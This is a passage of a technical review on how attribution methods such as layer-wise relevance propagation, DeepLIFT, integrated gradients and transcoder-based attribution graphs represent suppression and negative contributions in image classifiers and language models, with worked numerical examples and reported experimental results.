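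In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the sequence itself converges to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The columns of the first matrix form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces non-negative combinations of these columns, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows with each layer. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where distant units share no inputs.

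Negative entries can stop the narrowing, but they don't always. Changing the matrix to [[2, −1], [1, 2]] keeps the two classes' scores at right angles at every depth. After three layers they are (2, 11) and (−11, 2). With [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the scores after three layers are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), so one class's map is almost the other's with the signs reversed.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors and passing both back through the earlier layers. If the results point in the same direction, those layers have erased the difference. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all the modified rules they tested except DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions, though α = 5, β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged even though it produces negative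 scores. The basic rule did not converge, because it is equivalent to gradient times input. In a network with only six layers, the positive-only rule's median similarity was above 0.999999.

This explains why Gibaru and Nyiri found nearly identical maps for the top two classes under every rule except the basic one. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image datasets show one labelled object per picture, so a map of the object looks like a map of the right class. Using the basic rule in the last dense layers and the alpha-beta rule below them, as many analysts do, helped only partly. On VGG-16, changing the class could then brighten or dim whole regions but not change the details within them, and on ResNet-50 the global convergence remained.

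In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) dispute that rank one is the main cause. Their account also covers guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass but keeps the negative weights, so its matrices aren't all non-negative. They argue that filtering out negative terms leaves a sum of the weights of active units, which tends to resemble the input. They prove that the attribution map is approximately the input image for a network with one wide hidden layer and suitably random weights.

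They also test a case in which they expect the two accounts to give different predictions. If the lower layers have already converged, the map should stay the same however the top layers are changed. Randomising the top weights left the maps largely intact, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. This is weaker evidence against the theorem than it looks, because a matrix that is mostly zeros can easily have columns at right angles, the case that the theorem excludes. The two explanations are also compatible, since in both the insensitivity comes from the missing negative terms.

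The distribution of relevance over paths may retain some of the information that a pixel map loses. *Playing the Network Backward* compares these distributions instead of pixel totals. When it randomised a network's weights layer by layer, the path distributions differed clearly from those of the trained network, even where the two pixel maps looked alike.

### DeepLIFT and RevealCancel

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, the one modified rule that passed the convergence test. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output and its value at a reference input (the baseline), passing that difference back through the network in a single sweep. Rescale, the simpler of its rules for activation functions, multiplies by the change in a unit's value divided by the change in its pre-activation.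 For Q with a reference of zero, this ratio is 1/1, so the inputs get +10 and −9.

The second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes in the pre-activation, Δz⁺ and Δz⁻, as two separate causes. If z₀ is the reference pre-activation and f the activation function, the positive part of the change in the unit's value is

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀ + Δz⁻)].

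The first bracket is the effect of excitation alone, and the second is its effect once suppression is present. Swapping the plus and minus superscripts gives Δh⁻. Excitation raises Q from 0 to 10 on its own and from 0 to 1 after suppression, for an average of +5.5. Suppression has no effect on its own, since Q is already at zero, but it lowers Q from 10 to 1 after excitation, for an average of −4.5.

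RevealCancel treats all the excitation and all the suppression as two players and gives each its Shapley value. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that RevealCancel splits the interaction effect equally between the two groups, then distributes each group's credit among its members in the same way as Rescale. The contributions still sum to the same total at every layer.

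In the small network at a = b = 1, with zero as the reference, RevealCancel gives these path scores:

| Weight path | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| a → h → y | +3 | +2.5 |
| b → h → y | −1 | −0.5 |
| a → g → y | 0 | −1 |
| b → g → y | 0 | +1 |
| Total for a | +3 | +1.5 |
| Total for b | −1 | +0.5 |

The totals equal the Shapley values because each hidden unit has exactly one excitatory and one suppressive input. Rescale assigns zero contribution to the paths through *g* because *g* is zero at both the reference and the input, but RevealCancel computes how *a* would have changed *g* without *b*.

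Asking the same question can also turn noise into attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues note that a unit below its threshold may be receiving nothing meaningful, in which case its inputs deserve no credit. They saw this in a network trained to detect two short patterns, called motifs, in simulated DNA. On the task of recognising when both motifs were present, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave one of them no positive credit. RevealCancel corrected this, but the cleanest results came from using it only in the dense layer near the output and using Rescale in the convolutional layers, where an inactive unit often means that its motif is absent.

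RevealCancel did best throughout on images of digits. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 157 pixels to erase from an image so that the network would classify it as a different digit, such as a 3 or a 6 instead of an 8. Erasing the pixels that RevealCancel chose shifted the log-odds towards the target digit more than erasing those chosen by integrated gradients, gradient times input or guided backpropagation. This is a fair test of class sensitivity, because erasing a pixel that supports both digits equally doesn't favour the target.

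Sixt and colleagues attributed DeepLIFT's resistance to convergence to how it handles negative weights, which turn positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. When they let positive relevance pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights, the maps converged like the others. Keeping separate positive and negative accounts is therefore not enough to prevent convergence. Relevance must also switch accounts at each negative weight, just as a weight path changes sign there. DeepLIFT can't avoid depending on the reference. The −4.5 at Q is also an average of 0 and −9, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the suppressor from the actual input.

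### Subtracting the other classes

For classifiers, Shrikumar and colleagues suggested subtracting each input's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to a given class. Like taking a logit difference, this removes contributions that raise every logit equally.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, added a similar subtraction to layer-wise relevance propagation. They had found that the positive-only rule produced almost the same map for each of a network's top three classes, and even for ten classes chosen at random from its top hundred. Their contrastive version makes one map for the target class and a second by spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes. It subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative results to zero. An alternative version makes the second map by reversing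 the signs of the target's last-layer weights.

For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary map for each class covered both animals, while the contrastive map highlighted the correct one. Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest-scoring pixel and measured the fall in the target's activation. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, the average fall rose from 0.162 to 0.209 with the first contrastive version. On VGG-16 it rose only from 0.371 to 0.384, and guided backpropagation reached 0.448. Guided backpropagation is known to produce much the same map for every class, so this kind of patch test does little to measure class sensitivity.

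Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction doesn't undo the convergence. In the three-layer matrix example, relevance of 1 for each class becomes (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27). Their difference, (1/27, −1/27), favours the right unit for each class. But the two differ by only 1/27 of the total relevance at each unit, and this difference shrinks threefold with every further layer. Setting the negative score to zero then removes the evidence against the target.

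Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the contrastive version's equal penalty on all the other classes. They set each class's starting relevance to the gradient of the target's probability with respect to that class's logit. If p is the target's probability and pₙ that of another class, the target starts with p(1 − p) and the other class with −p·pₙ. For example, if the target has a probability of 0.6 and the other two classes have 0.3 and 0.1, the target starts with +0.24 and the others with −0.18 and −0.06. The penalty thus falls mainly on other classes with high predicted probabilities. In a picture labelled "spider web", it almost entirely removed the spider's pixels.

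This method failed when the target filled the whole picture or was a minor part of it, in which case the penalties overwhelmed the target. It also sets negative results to zero at the end. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents both methods as ways to make explanations class-discriminative, which reasonably describes their aim. Neither method maps suppression, even with the negative scores restored, because a negative score in a difference map can mean that a pixel supports the target but supports its rivals more. Conversely, in the earlier example with the rival output r = −3b, input b lowers y but would still get a positive score for y − r.

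### When a negative score means "unimportant"

Relative attributing propagation, the method of Nam and colleagues, changes what the sign stands for. To stop positive and negative relevance from cancelling on the same pixels, they rank units by how much each one influences the next layer in either direction:

1. At the layer before the output, take the absolute value of each unit's relevance and rescale the results to keep the original total.
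2. At each unit further back, send its relevance R to the excitatory inputs in proportion to their contributions. Send the suppressive inputs an additional amount, R times the suppressive share of all absolute contributions.
3. Add up the additional amounts and subtract the total in equal parts from all active units in the layer below, so that relevance is conserved.

If Q has a relevance of 1 and a third input that is active but contributes nothing, the excitatory input gets 1 and the suppressive input gets an additional 9/19, or about 0.47. Subtracting a third of this additional relevance from each of the three inputs leaves +0.84 for the excitatory input, +0.32 for the suppressive input and −0.16 for the input that contributes nothing.

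The suppressor's score is positive, and the only negative score belongs to an input with no effect on Q. Nam and colleagues state that their criterion is the amount of the contribution, not its direction. Their maps separate objects from backgrounds well, and they report clear gains on tests of this separation. However, the blue regions in such a map are misleading for someone looking for suppression.

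Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, return to the overlap between positive and negative relevance, which they call a paradox of the conservation rule. The overlap arises because highly active units receive most of the relevance, whatever its sign. They also object that the contrastive methods can spread positive or negative relevance to background areas unrelated to either class. But their own method counts only the positive attributions that outweigh the negative ones as evidence, so it too is designed to isolate the object rather than list what opposed it.

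### Images that excite and inhibit at once

An alternative to repairing the map is to look for images that show suppression. The images that drive a unit's pre-activation furthest below zero often bear no visible relation to what the unit detects. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin and colleagues report an experiment in which people could learn to predict a unit's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones in the first layer of InceptionV1, but not in later layers. They instead look for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same unit. On these images, the effect of the negative weights is visible, because the unit would fire without them.

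They score each unit i in an earlier layer by gradient times activation, Sᵢ, and add up the two signs separately:

E⁺ = the sum of all positive Sᵢ, and E⁻ = the sum of the absolute values of all negative Sᵢ.

P has E⁺ = 1 and E⁻ = 0, while Q has E⁺ = 10 and E⁻ = 9, so E⁺ − E⁻ is 1 for both. An image is maximally tense when both sums are large. The two sums are a useful explanation only if E⁺ − E⁻ is close to the value being explained. Hamblin and colleagues found that this difference correlated almost perfectly with the final logits when they measured the scores at most hidden layers, but the correlation broke down at the pixels.

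Hamblin and colleagues' main example is a curve-detecting unit in InceptionV1. Curves in one orientation excite it and curves in the opposing orientation inhibit it. Some tense images contain both kinds of curve in different places, which a signed heatmap shows well. In others, different features at the same position excite and inhibit the unit. An ordinary signed heatmap would add these contributions together and show little or nothing, so they give such positions a third colour.

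A colour doesn't show what the opposing features are, so they take a tense image whose pre-activation is just below zero and generate two new pictures from it. One strengthens the features with positive scores, and the other strengthens those with negative scores, starting either from noise or from the original image. To show a unit's behaviour across many images, they select the 10,000 images with the largest scores out of 100,000 and arrange them by which earlier features excite or inhibit the unit. In one such atlas, broad, blurry patterns inhibit a unit, and the useful region is where they occur together with patterns that excite it, because there the inhibition keeps the response moderate.

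Tension can arise even when two concepts don't conflict. A network can represent more features than it has units by having several features share units, which is called superposition. An unrelated feature may then excite a unit by accident, and a negative weight may be there to cancel that excitation.

Hamblin and colleagues demonstrate this with small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. Computing these exactly takes 12 hidden units, one for each sign of each input, and with that many, each input affects only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 hidden units, inputs also excite and inhibit outputs other than their own. These effects roughly cancel, so the network still works, but the scores look just like those of a tense image.

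They contrast this with exclusive or, a function that requires suppression and is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With enough hidden units, a unit for "either input" excites the output and a unit for "both inputs" inhibits it, so the tension when both are on is part of the computation. When the network has too few hidden units, this useful tension appears alongside the accidental kind, and the scores alone don't distinguish them.

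In a trained image classifier, nobody knows in advance which features ought to interact, so Hamblin and colleagues look for indirect evidence of accidental interference. Such interference should affect many units at once, so the same images should be tense for many of them. For 20 random units in each layer of InceptionV1, the most exciting images were almost all different from unit to unit at every depth, but the most tense images overlapped heavily in the deeper layers. The overlap doesn't prove interference, because some features may share suppressors. It does make a large E⁻ in a deep layer poor evidence that an image contains something opposed to the feature. The negative contribution is real in either case, since removing it would raise the unit's pre-activation.

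## Finding what holds a unit at zero

Once suppression closes a unit's gate, the negative contribution no longer reaches the output, so most attribution methods give it a score of zero. Finding the cause requires examining the unit's value before the gate, and sometimes examining inputs other than the one being explained.

### Why a closed gate hides its cause

The gradient of a ReLU unit's value with respect to its pre-activation is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. At a = b = 1, the gradient of y with respect to b through unit g is therefore

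−2 × 0 × −2 = 0,

where the outer factors are the two weights on the path. The result would still be zero if b's weight into g were −200, or if b had no connection to g at all. As with the path scores of Liu and colleagues, integrating the gradient helps only if the gate is open somewhere between the baseline and the input.

The pre-activation of g doesn't pass through the gate, so its gradient is not zero:

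z = a − 2b = 1 − 2 = −1.

Because a contributes +1 to g and b contributes −2, b is the suppressor, and it counteracts the excitation from a.

Removing b raises the pre-activation by 2 and opens the gate, but g rises only from 0 to 1, because half of the increase goes to bringing the unit up to its threshold. The effect of b on g's output is therefore −1, not −2. To measure the effect on y through g alone, we hold h at 2 and let g rise to 1, which lowers y from 2 to 0. Letting only h respond raises y from 2 to 3. When both respond, y falls from 2 to 1.

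In a deeper network, this calculation gives the contributions of the units one layer below. To trace the cause further back, an analyst can treat the pre-activation as the output to explain and apply any of the earlier methods. If there is another closed gate on the path, the calculation has to be repeated there. Doing this for every inactive unit would take a lot of computation, so it makes sense to start with the units that would affect the output most if they became active. The size of that effect depends on both a unit's value without suppression and its onward weights.

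### Two suppressors, each strong enough alone

The unit k = ReLU(a − 2b − 2c) takes a third input, c. With all three inputs at 1, its pre-activation is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. Removing either b or c alone raises this to −1, so the unit stays at zero. Removing both raises it to 1, so the unit outputs 1. Someone who removed only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither b nor c matters.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates this problem to an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar case to criticise methods that perturb one input at a time. Their network is

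y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂).

When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, with a reference of zero, gives each input a score of +½. The rule works here because the bias keeps the hidden unit on at the reference. For k, the same rule gives every input a score of zero, because k is off at both the reference and the actual input.

| Score for k at a = b = c = 1 | a | b | c |
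|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the pre-activation | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Change in k when the input is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RevealCancel from zero | +½ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Shapley values from zero | +⅓ | −⅙ | −⅙ |

RevealCancel finds both suppressors because it treats them as one group. It gives the group −½, then divides this equally because their contributions are equal. Each suppressor's −¼ is a fair share of the credit, but its effect is not weak, since either input alone would take k from 1 to 0.

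We can see which tests will work by adding up the contributions to a unit. Let E be the total excitation and S the total suppression, both as positive numbers, so that the pre-activation is E − S. For a unit that is off, a suppressor of size s

- opens the gate when removed if s > S − E
- keeps the gate closed without help from other suppressors if s ≥ E.

For k, E is 1 and S is 4. Each suppressor has size 2, so removing one doesn't provide the 3 needed to open the gate, and either one alone exceeds the 1 needed to keep it closed. The reverse is true of m = ReLU(3a − 2b − 2c), which turns on if either b or c is removed, because neither can keep it off alone.

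| Inputs present | Pre-activation of k | k | Pre-activation of m | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a and b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Removal tests start from the top row, where removing one suppressor changes m but not k. Addition tests start from the bottom row and add one suppressor at a time. Adding either b or c shuts k off but only lowers m from 3 to 1. With two suppressors, both tests use the same middle rows and differ only in whether they compare those rows with the top or the bottom row.

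Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases as logic gates. Closing k is an OR gate because b or c is enough, and closing m is an AND gate because it takes both. They show that removal tests recover all the causes in an AND gate but not in an OR gate, while restoring tests do the opposite. Both tests find causes whose effects add up. Running both therefore finds all three kinds and distinguishes between them, if the two tests use comparable thresholds for what counts as an effect. If the thresholds differ, an additive cause may pass only one test and look like part of an AND or OR gate.

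Mueller likewise recommends activating components that are off as well as removing those that are on. Testing every combination of suppressors would be more thorough, but 20 suppressors have more than a million combinations. For a single unit with known contributions, this is unnecessary because we can rank the suppressors by size and remove the largest first until the total removed exceeds S − E. This gives the smallest set whose removal opens the gate. The shortcut fails when the suppressors are several layers back, because removing one may turn on other units and change the remaining contributions.

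It is less clear how often trained networks contain such cases. Mueller points out that causes of the same effect often add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. In 2024 he knew of no demonstration that a large language model had simultaneous causes that were each sufficient for the same effect. Chen and colleagues have since identified OR gates in language models. These gates typically connect backup paths for the same function.

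An input that holds a unit at zero may not affect the output. Suppose b's weight into h were −2 instead of −1. At a = b = 1, h would be 1, g would be 0 and y would be 1. Without b, h would be 3, g would be 1 and y would still be 1. Input b keeps g at zero, and g being at zero raises y, but b has no net effect on y. Mueller gives the example of a falling boulder that makes a hiker duck. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't. Mueller recommends keeping such local causes in an explanation because they show how the intermediate units get their values.

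### Suppressors that are missing from the input

So far, the suppressor has been part of the input. At a = 1 and b = 0, by contrast, h and g depend on the absence of b, which attributions from a zero baseline can't show. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues define such an encoded absence formally. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input, if adding the concept to that input would lower the neuron's activation:

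f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]),

where f is the neuron's activation, x is the rest of the input, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A concept is any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. It need not correspond to a word.

They prove by construction that a network can encode the absence of a concept. The neuron that encodes it needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of excitation to make it active when the concept is missing. The excitation can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a bias. Unit h meets both conditions, and its excitation comes from a.

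Whether g encodes the absence of b depends on the context and on which value we measure. When a = 0, g has no excitation, and adding b lowers its pre-activation but not its output. In that context, it does so only if we measure pre-activation.

Hesse and colleagues propose two ways to find these concepts. One, which they call non-target attribution, is to compute attributions for a class on inputs from other classes. For example, the snout in a photograph of a Sussex spaniel may get a negative score for the class "Irish setter". Attributions on photographs of Irish setters can't show this, because those photographs don't contain the snouts of other breeds.

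This can go wrong in the small network. At a = 1, b = 0, adding b raises y from 1 to 2, so by the definition y does not encode the absence of b. But integrated gradients from zero, computed at a = b = 1, gives b a score of −1, which suggests that it does. The score reflects b's effect on h but not its closing of g. Attributing the two pre-activations separately gives b scores of −1 at h and −2 at g, which correctly shows that both units encode the absence of b.

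The other way is to search for the input that gives the lowest pre-activation. An analyst can look through existing images or generate a new one by repeatedly adjusting an image using the gradient.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already used optimisation to produce both strongly negative and strongly positive examples. It explains that unconstrained optimisation tends to fill an image with high-frequency noise that the network responds to but real photographs do not contain. Common remedies include penalising fine detail and requiring the response to persist when the image is slightly shifted or rotated. Searching a collection of real images avoids the noise, but it can find only the suppressors in that collection.

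Minimising a unit's pre-activation also removes the excitation it receives. If a and b can range from 0 to 1, the lowest pre-activation of g is −2, at a = 0 and b = 1. This correctly identifies b as a possible suppressor, but with a = 0, g would be off even without b. To find out whether b can suppress g when it is active, we have to add b to an input that excites g.

### Tests with known answers

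Hesse and colleagues first built a network by hand, based on a model of how flies detect motion. The network takes two consecutive video frames, and its first layer detects rightward and leftward motion separately. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when there is no leftward motion to cancel it. A second output averages the two.

For the subtracting output, integrated gradients on a video of rightward motion highlighted only that motion, and the most activating patch also showed only rightward motion. On a video with motion in both directions, integrated gradients gave the leftward motion a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed leftward motion. For the averaging output, the lowest activation was zero, which is correct because nothing suppresses it. This confirms that the methods can recover a known suppressor,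 but only in a network where the suppressor connects directly to the output, with no hidden gate to conceal it.

They then trained a small network to detect green pixels in images. Each image had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half also had one green pixel. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to the other colours and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. Ordinary attribution on an image without green therefore highlighted the other pixels, although images of both classes contain them. Attribution for the same output on an image with a green pixel gave that pixel a negative score.

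The other colours also suppressed the "green pixel" output, even though they carried no information about the class. The two outputs had roughly mirrored weights, so this may be a side effect of how the network learned to separate them. A network may therefore encode an absence that does not help it do its task.

This experiment also shows how encoded absences differ from counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would alter the prediction. Hesse and colleagues applied a method that swaps patches between two images until the predicted class changes. The method correctly located the green pixel, but a swap both removes and adds content, so it couldn't show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence or both.

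### Inserting suppressors into photographs

For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, nobody knows the suppressors in advance. Hesse and colleagues therefore searched the photographs for the patches that least activated each channel or neuron in a late layer. They then took the 100 images that most activated that channel or neuron and pasted a 48 × 48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, using either a least activating patch or a random one. The random patches controlled for the effects of adding unnatural edges and covering part of the image.

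| Network | Least activating patch | Random patch | No patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the average activation, while random patches had little effect. The images were chosen because they excite the channel, so this is evidence that the least activating patches actively suppress it rather than just fail to excite it. With 64 × 64 patches, the average activation fell below zero in both networks. The effect was much smaller in the vision transformer. The transformer's figures are also on a different scale, because Hesse and colleagues measured the lowest activation at any position in the image instead of the average.

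The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of the 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These high counts are unsurprising because, under the definition, almost any unit with a negative weight and some excitation encodes an absence. The size of the effect is more informative. In ResNet-50, it was large in the first and last of the four blocks but modest in the middle two. In the third block, the least activating patches lowered the average only to 0.18, compared with 0.24 for random patches.

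The same test distinguishes encoded absences from logical labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe a neuron by a formula such as "A and not B". They mark the image regions where the neuron is active and search for the formula whose regions overlap most with them. "Not B" therefore means that the neuron tends to be inactive where B appears. A wheel detector could get the label "not sky" because wheels and sky occupy different parts of a photograph, even if no negative weight connects a sky detector to it.

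In the VGG19 channels where this method found a "not" concept, inserting that concept gave an average activation of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. The labels may still describe where neurons are active, but they don't indicate what suppresses those neurons.

To see what the suppressors were for, Hesse and colleagues examined channels that were important for particular classes. In three examples, the channel responded to features of one class and was lowest for features of similar classes. For example, the patches that least activated a channel supporting "Border Collie" included some of another breed, the Leonberger. This pattern would help a classifier distinguish similar breeds. However, the researchers chose three patches by hand from the eight with the lowest activation for each channel, and the full sets contained a wider mixture of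 concepts.

Suppressing a channel doesn't necessarily change the prediction. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in ResNet-50 and pasted its eight least activating patches near the image's borders. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches also contain evidence for other classes. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the prediction changed for only 8.2% of images with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. Suppression alone therefore had some effect, but most of the changed predictions depended on new excitation. The result may understate the total effect of suppression, since the patches targeted only one channel.

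### Noise, cost and mixed concepts

Negative attributions are common even when an image contains no known suppressor. Hesse and colleagues inserted a coloured patch into photographs of skin lesions, which lowered a network's output for "malignant" from −0.06 to −0.73. The average total of negative attributions rose from 927 to 1,469, so most of the final total was present before the patch, whether from noise or from other parts of the image that also counted against malignancy. The drop in output is more direct evidence of suppression than the attributions are.

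Computing attributions for every class on images from every other class also takes a lot of computation. Training with these extra attributions roughly doubled the computation with only two classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Finding the least activating patches first, then computing attributions only on the images they came from, takes less. For ResNet-50, ten such images per channel had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for ten random images. Choosing images this way finds more suppression than choosing them at random, but the random images also scored high, which is another reason to check negative scores.

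A weakness of this check is that the definition requires a concept to appear or disappear while everything else stays the same, which isn't possible in a photograph. Removing a dog's snout leaves a hole that something must fill, and pasting one into a corner covers whatever was there. In the green-pixel and skin-lesion tests, Hesse and colleagues compared pasted patches with insertions that followed the way they had generated the data. Both lowered the output. The drop was the same size for the green pixel, but somewhat larger with pasted patches for the skin lesions. This supports using patches, though the suppressor was already known in both tests.

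A unit may also respond to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Its suppressors could be just as varied, and a search for the lowest input would find only one of them. Hesse and colleagues extend the definition to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its units. The search then minimises v · z, where v is the direction and z is the layer's vector of pre-activations, and otherwise works as before. Someone still has to find directions that correspond to single concepts.

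The meaning of a low value also depends on the activation function. A tanh unit can output negative numbers, so a network could represent the presence of a concept by a negative value and its absence by a positive one. Minimising its output would then find the concept that the unit detects instead of one that suppresses it.

### Removing a shortcut that works through absence

The skin-lesion experiment shows why missing suppressors can matter in practice. In a public collection of lesion photographs, coloured patches appear more often beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to rely on them. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this imbalance by adding a patch to every benign training image and none to the malignant ones.

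An existing remedy penalises attributions on the patch to the correct class's output during training. The correct class is "benign" whenever a patch is present. This discourages the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign", but a patch can still lower the output for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for attributions to the "malignant" output on the same images. They averaged the results over five training runs.

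| Training method | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the correct class | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The scores are average accuracies over the two classes, so guessing would give 0.5. With no penalty, the network relied almost entirely on the patch. Penalising the correct class helped, but the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them, compared with 88% of those without. The second penalty raised the first figure to 43% and left the second unchanged.

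The benefit varied in other settings. When only half of the training images followed the biased pattern, adding the second penalty raised accuracy on images with reversed patches from 0.46 to 0.64. For a vision transformer trained on the fully biased data, it raised this accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias, because their network's accuracy on images without patches matched the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased data. But they chose the penalty strength using unbiased data, which a developer with only biased data would not have. The comparison also leaves out images with patches. Adding a patch to malignant images cut accuracy from 88% to 43%, so the network still used the patch as evidence against malignancy.

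## Tracing suppression in language models

Silenced units are a bigger problem in language models, because nearly all of the units researchers use to explain these models are off at any given moment. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are small feedforward networks that process each token separately. The path sum covers the MLP layers but not attention, because the weights attention uses to combine tokens change with the text.

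### A feedforward graph for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to turn this computation into a feedforward graph. The method first replaces the MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output with only a few active units, called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

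A feature's gate works much like a ReLU unit's, but it opens only when the pre-activation passes a threshold. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token, or fewer than one in 100,000.

Transcoders only approximate the MLP layers they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer research model with transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term at each layer, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the model uses the denominators to normalise the size of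 its vectors.

With these changes, the new model exactly reproduces the original output for that prompt. Its only nonlinearity is the features' gates, so the path sum applies again, with features in place of neurons.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

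A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the total weight of all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature. These paths run through the residual stream and through attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

An edge can therefore hide positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. Suppose a feature with an activation of 2 reaches a later feature directly with a weight of 0.5 and through an attention head with a weight of −3, and the head's attention to that token is 0.4. The total weight is 0.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.7, so the edge is 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4. If the attention were 0.1 instead, the edge would be +0.4. Whether one feature suppresses another can depend on the attention pattern, which is held fixed in the graph.

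Suppression appears as a negative edge when the target is active or is a logit. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. In its graph, features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the method to open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they describe the edges as exact, provided that the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. Error terms are a more visible gap, because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated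 the features for refusing. Groups that rebuilt the method on open models also report, in a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, that error terms often block the important parts of a graph. In the Anthropic team's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

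### How pruning treats negative edges

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

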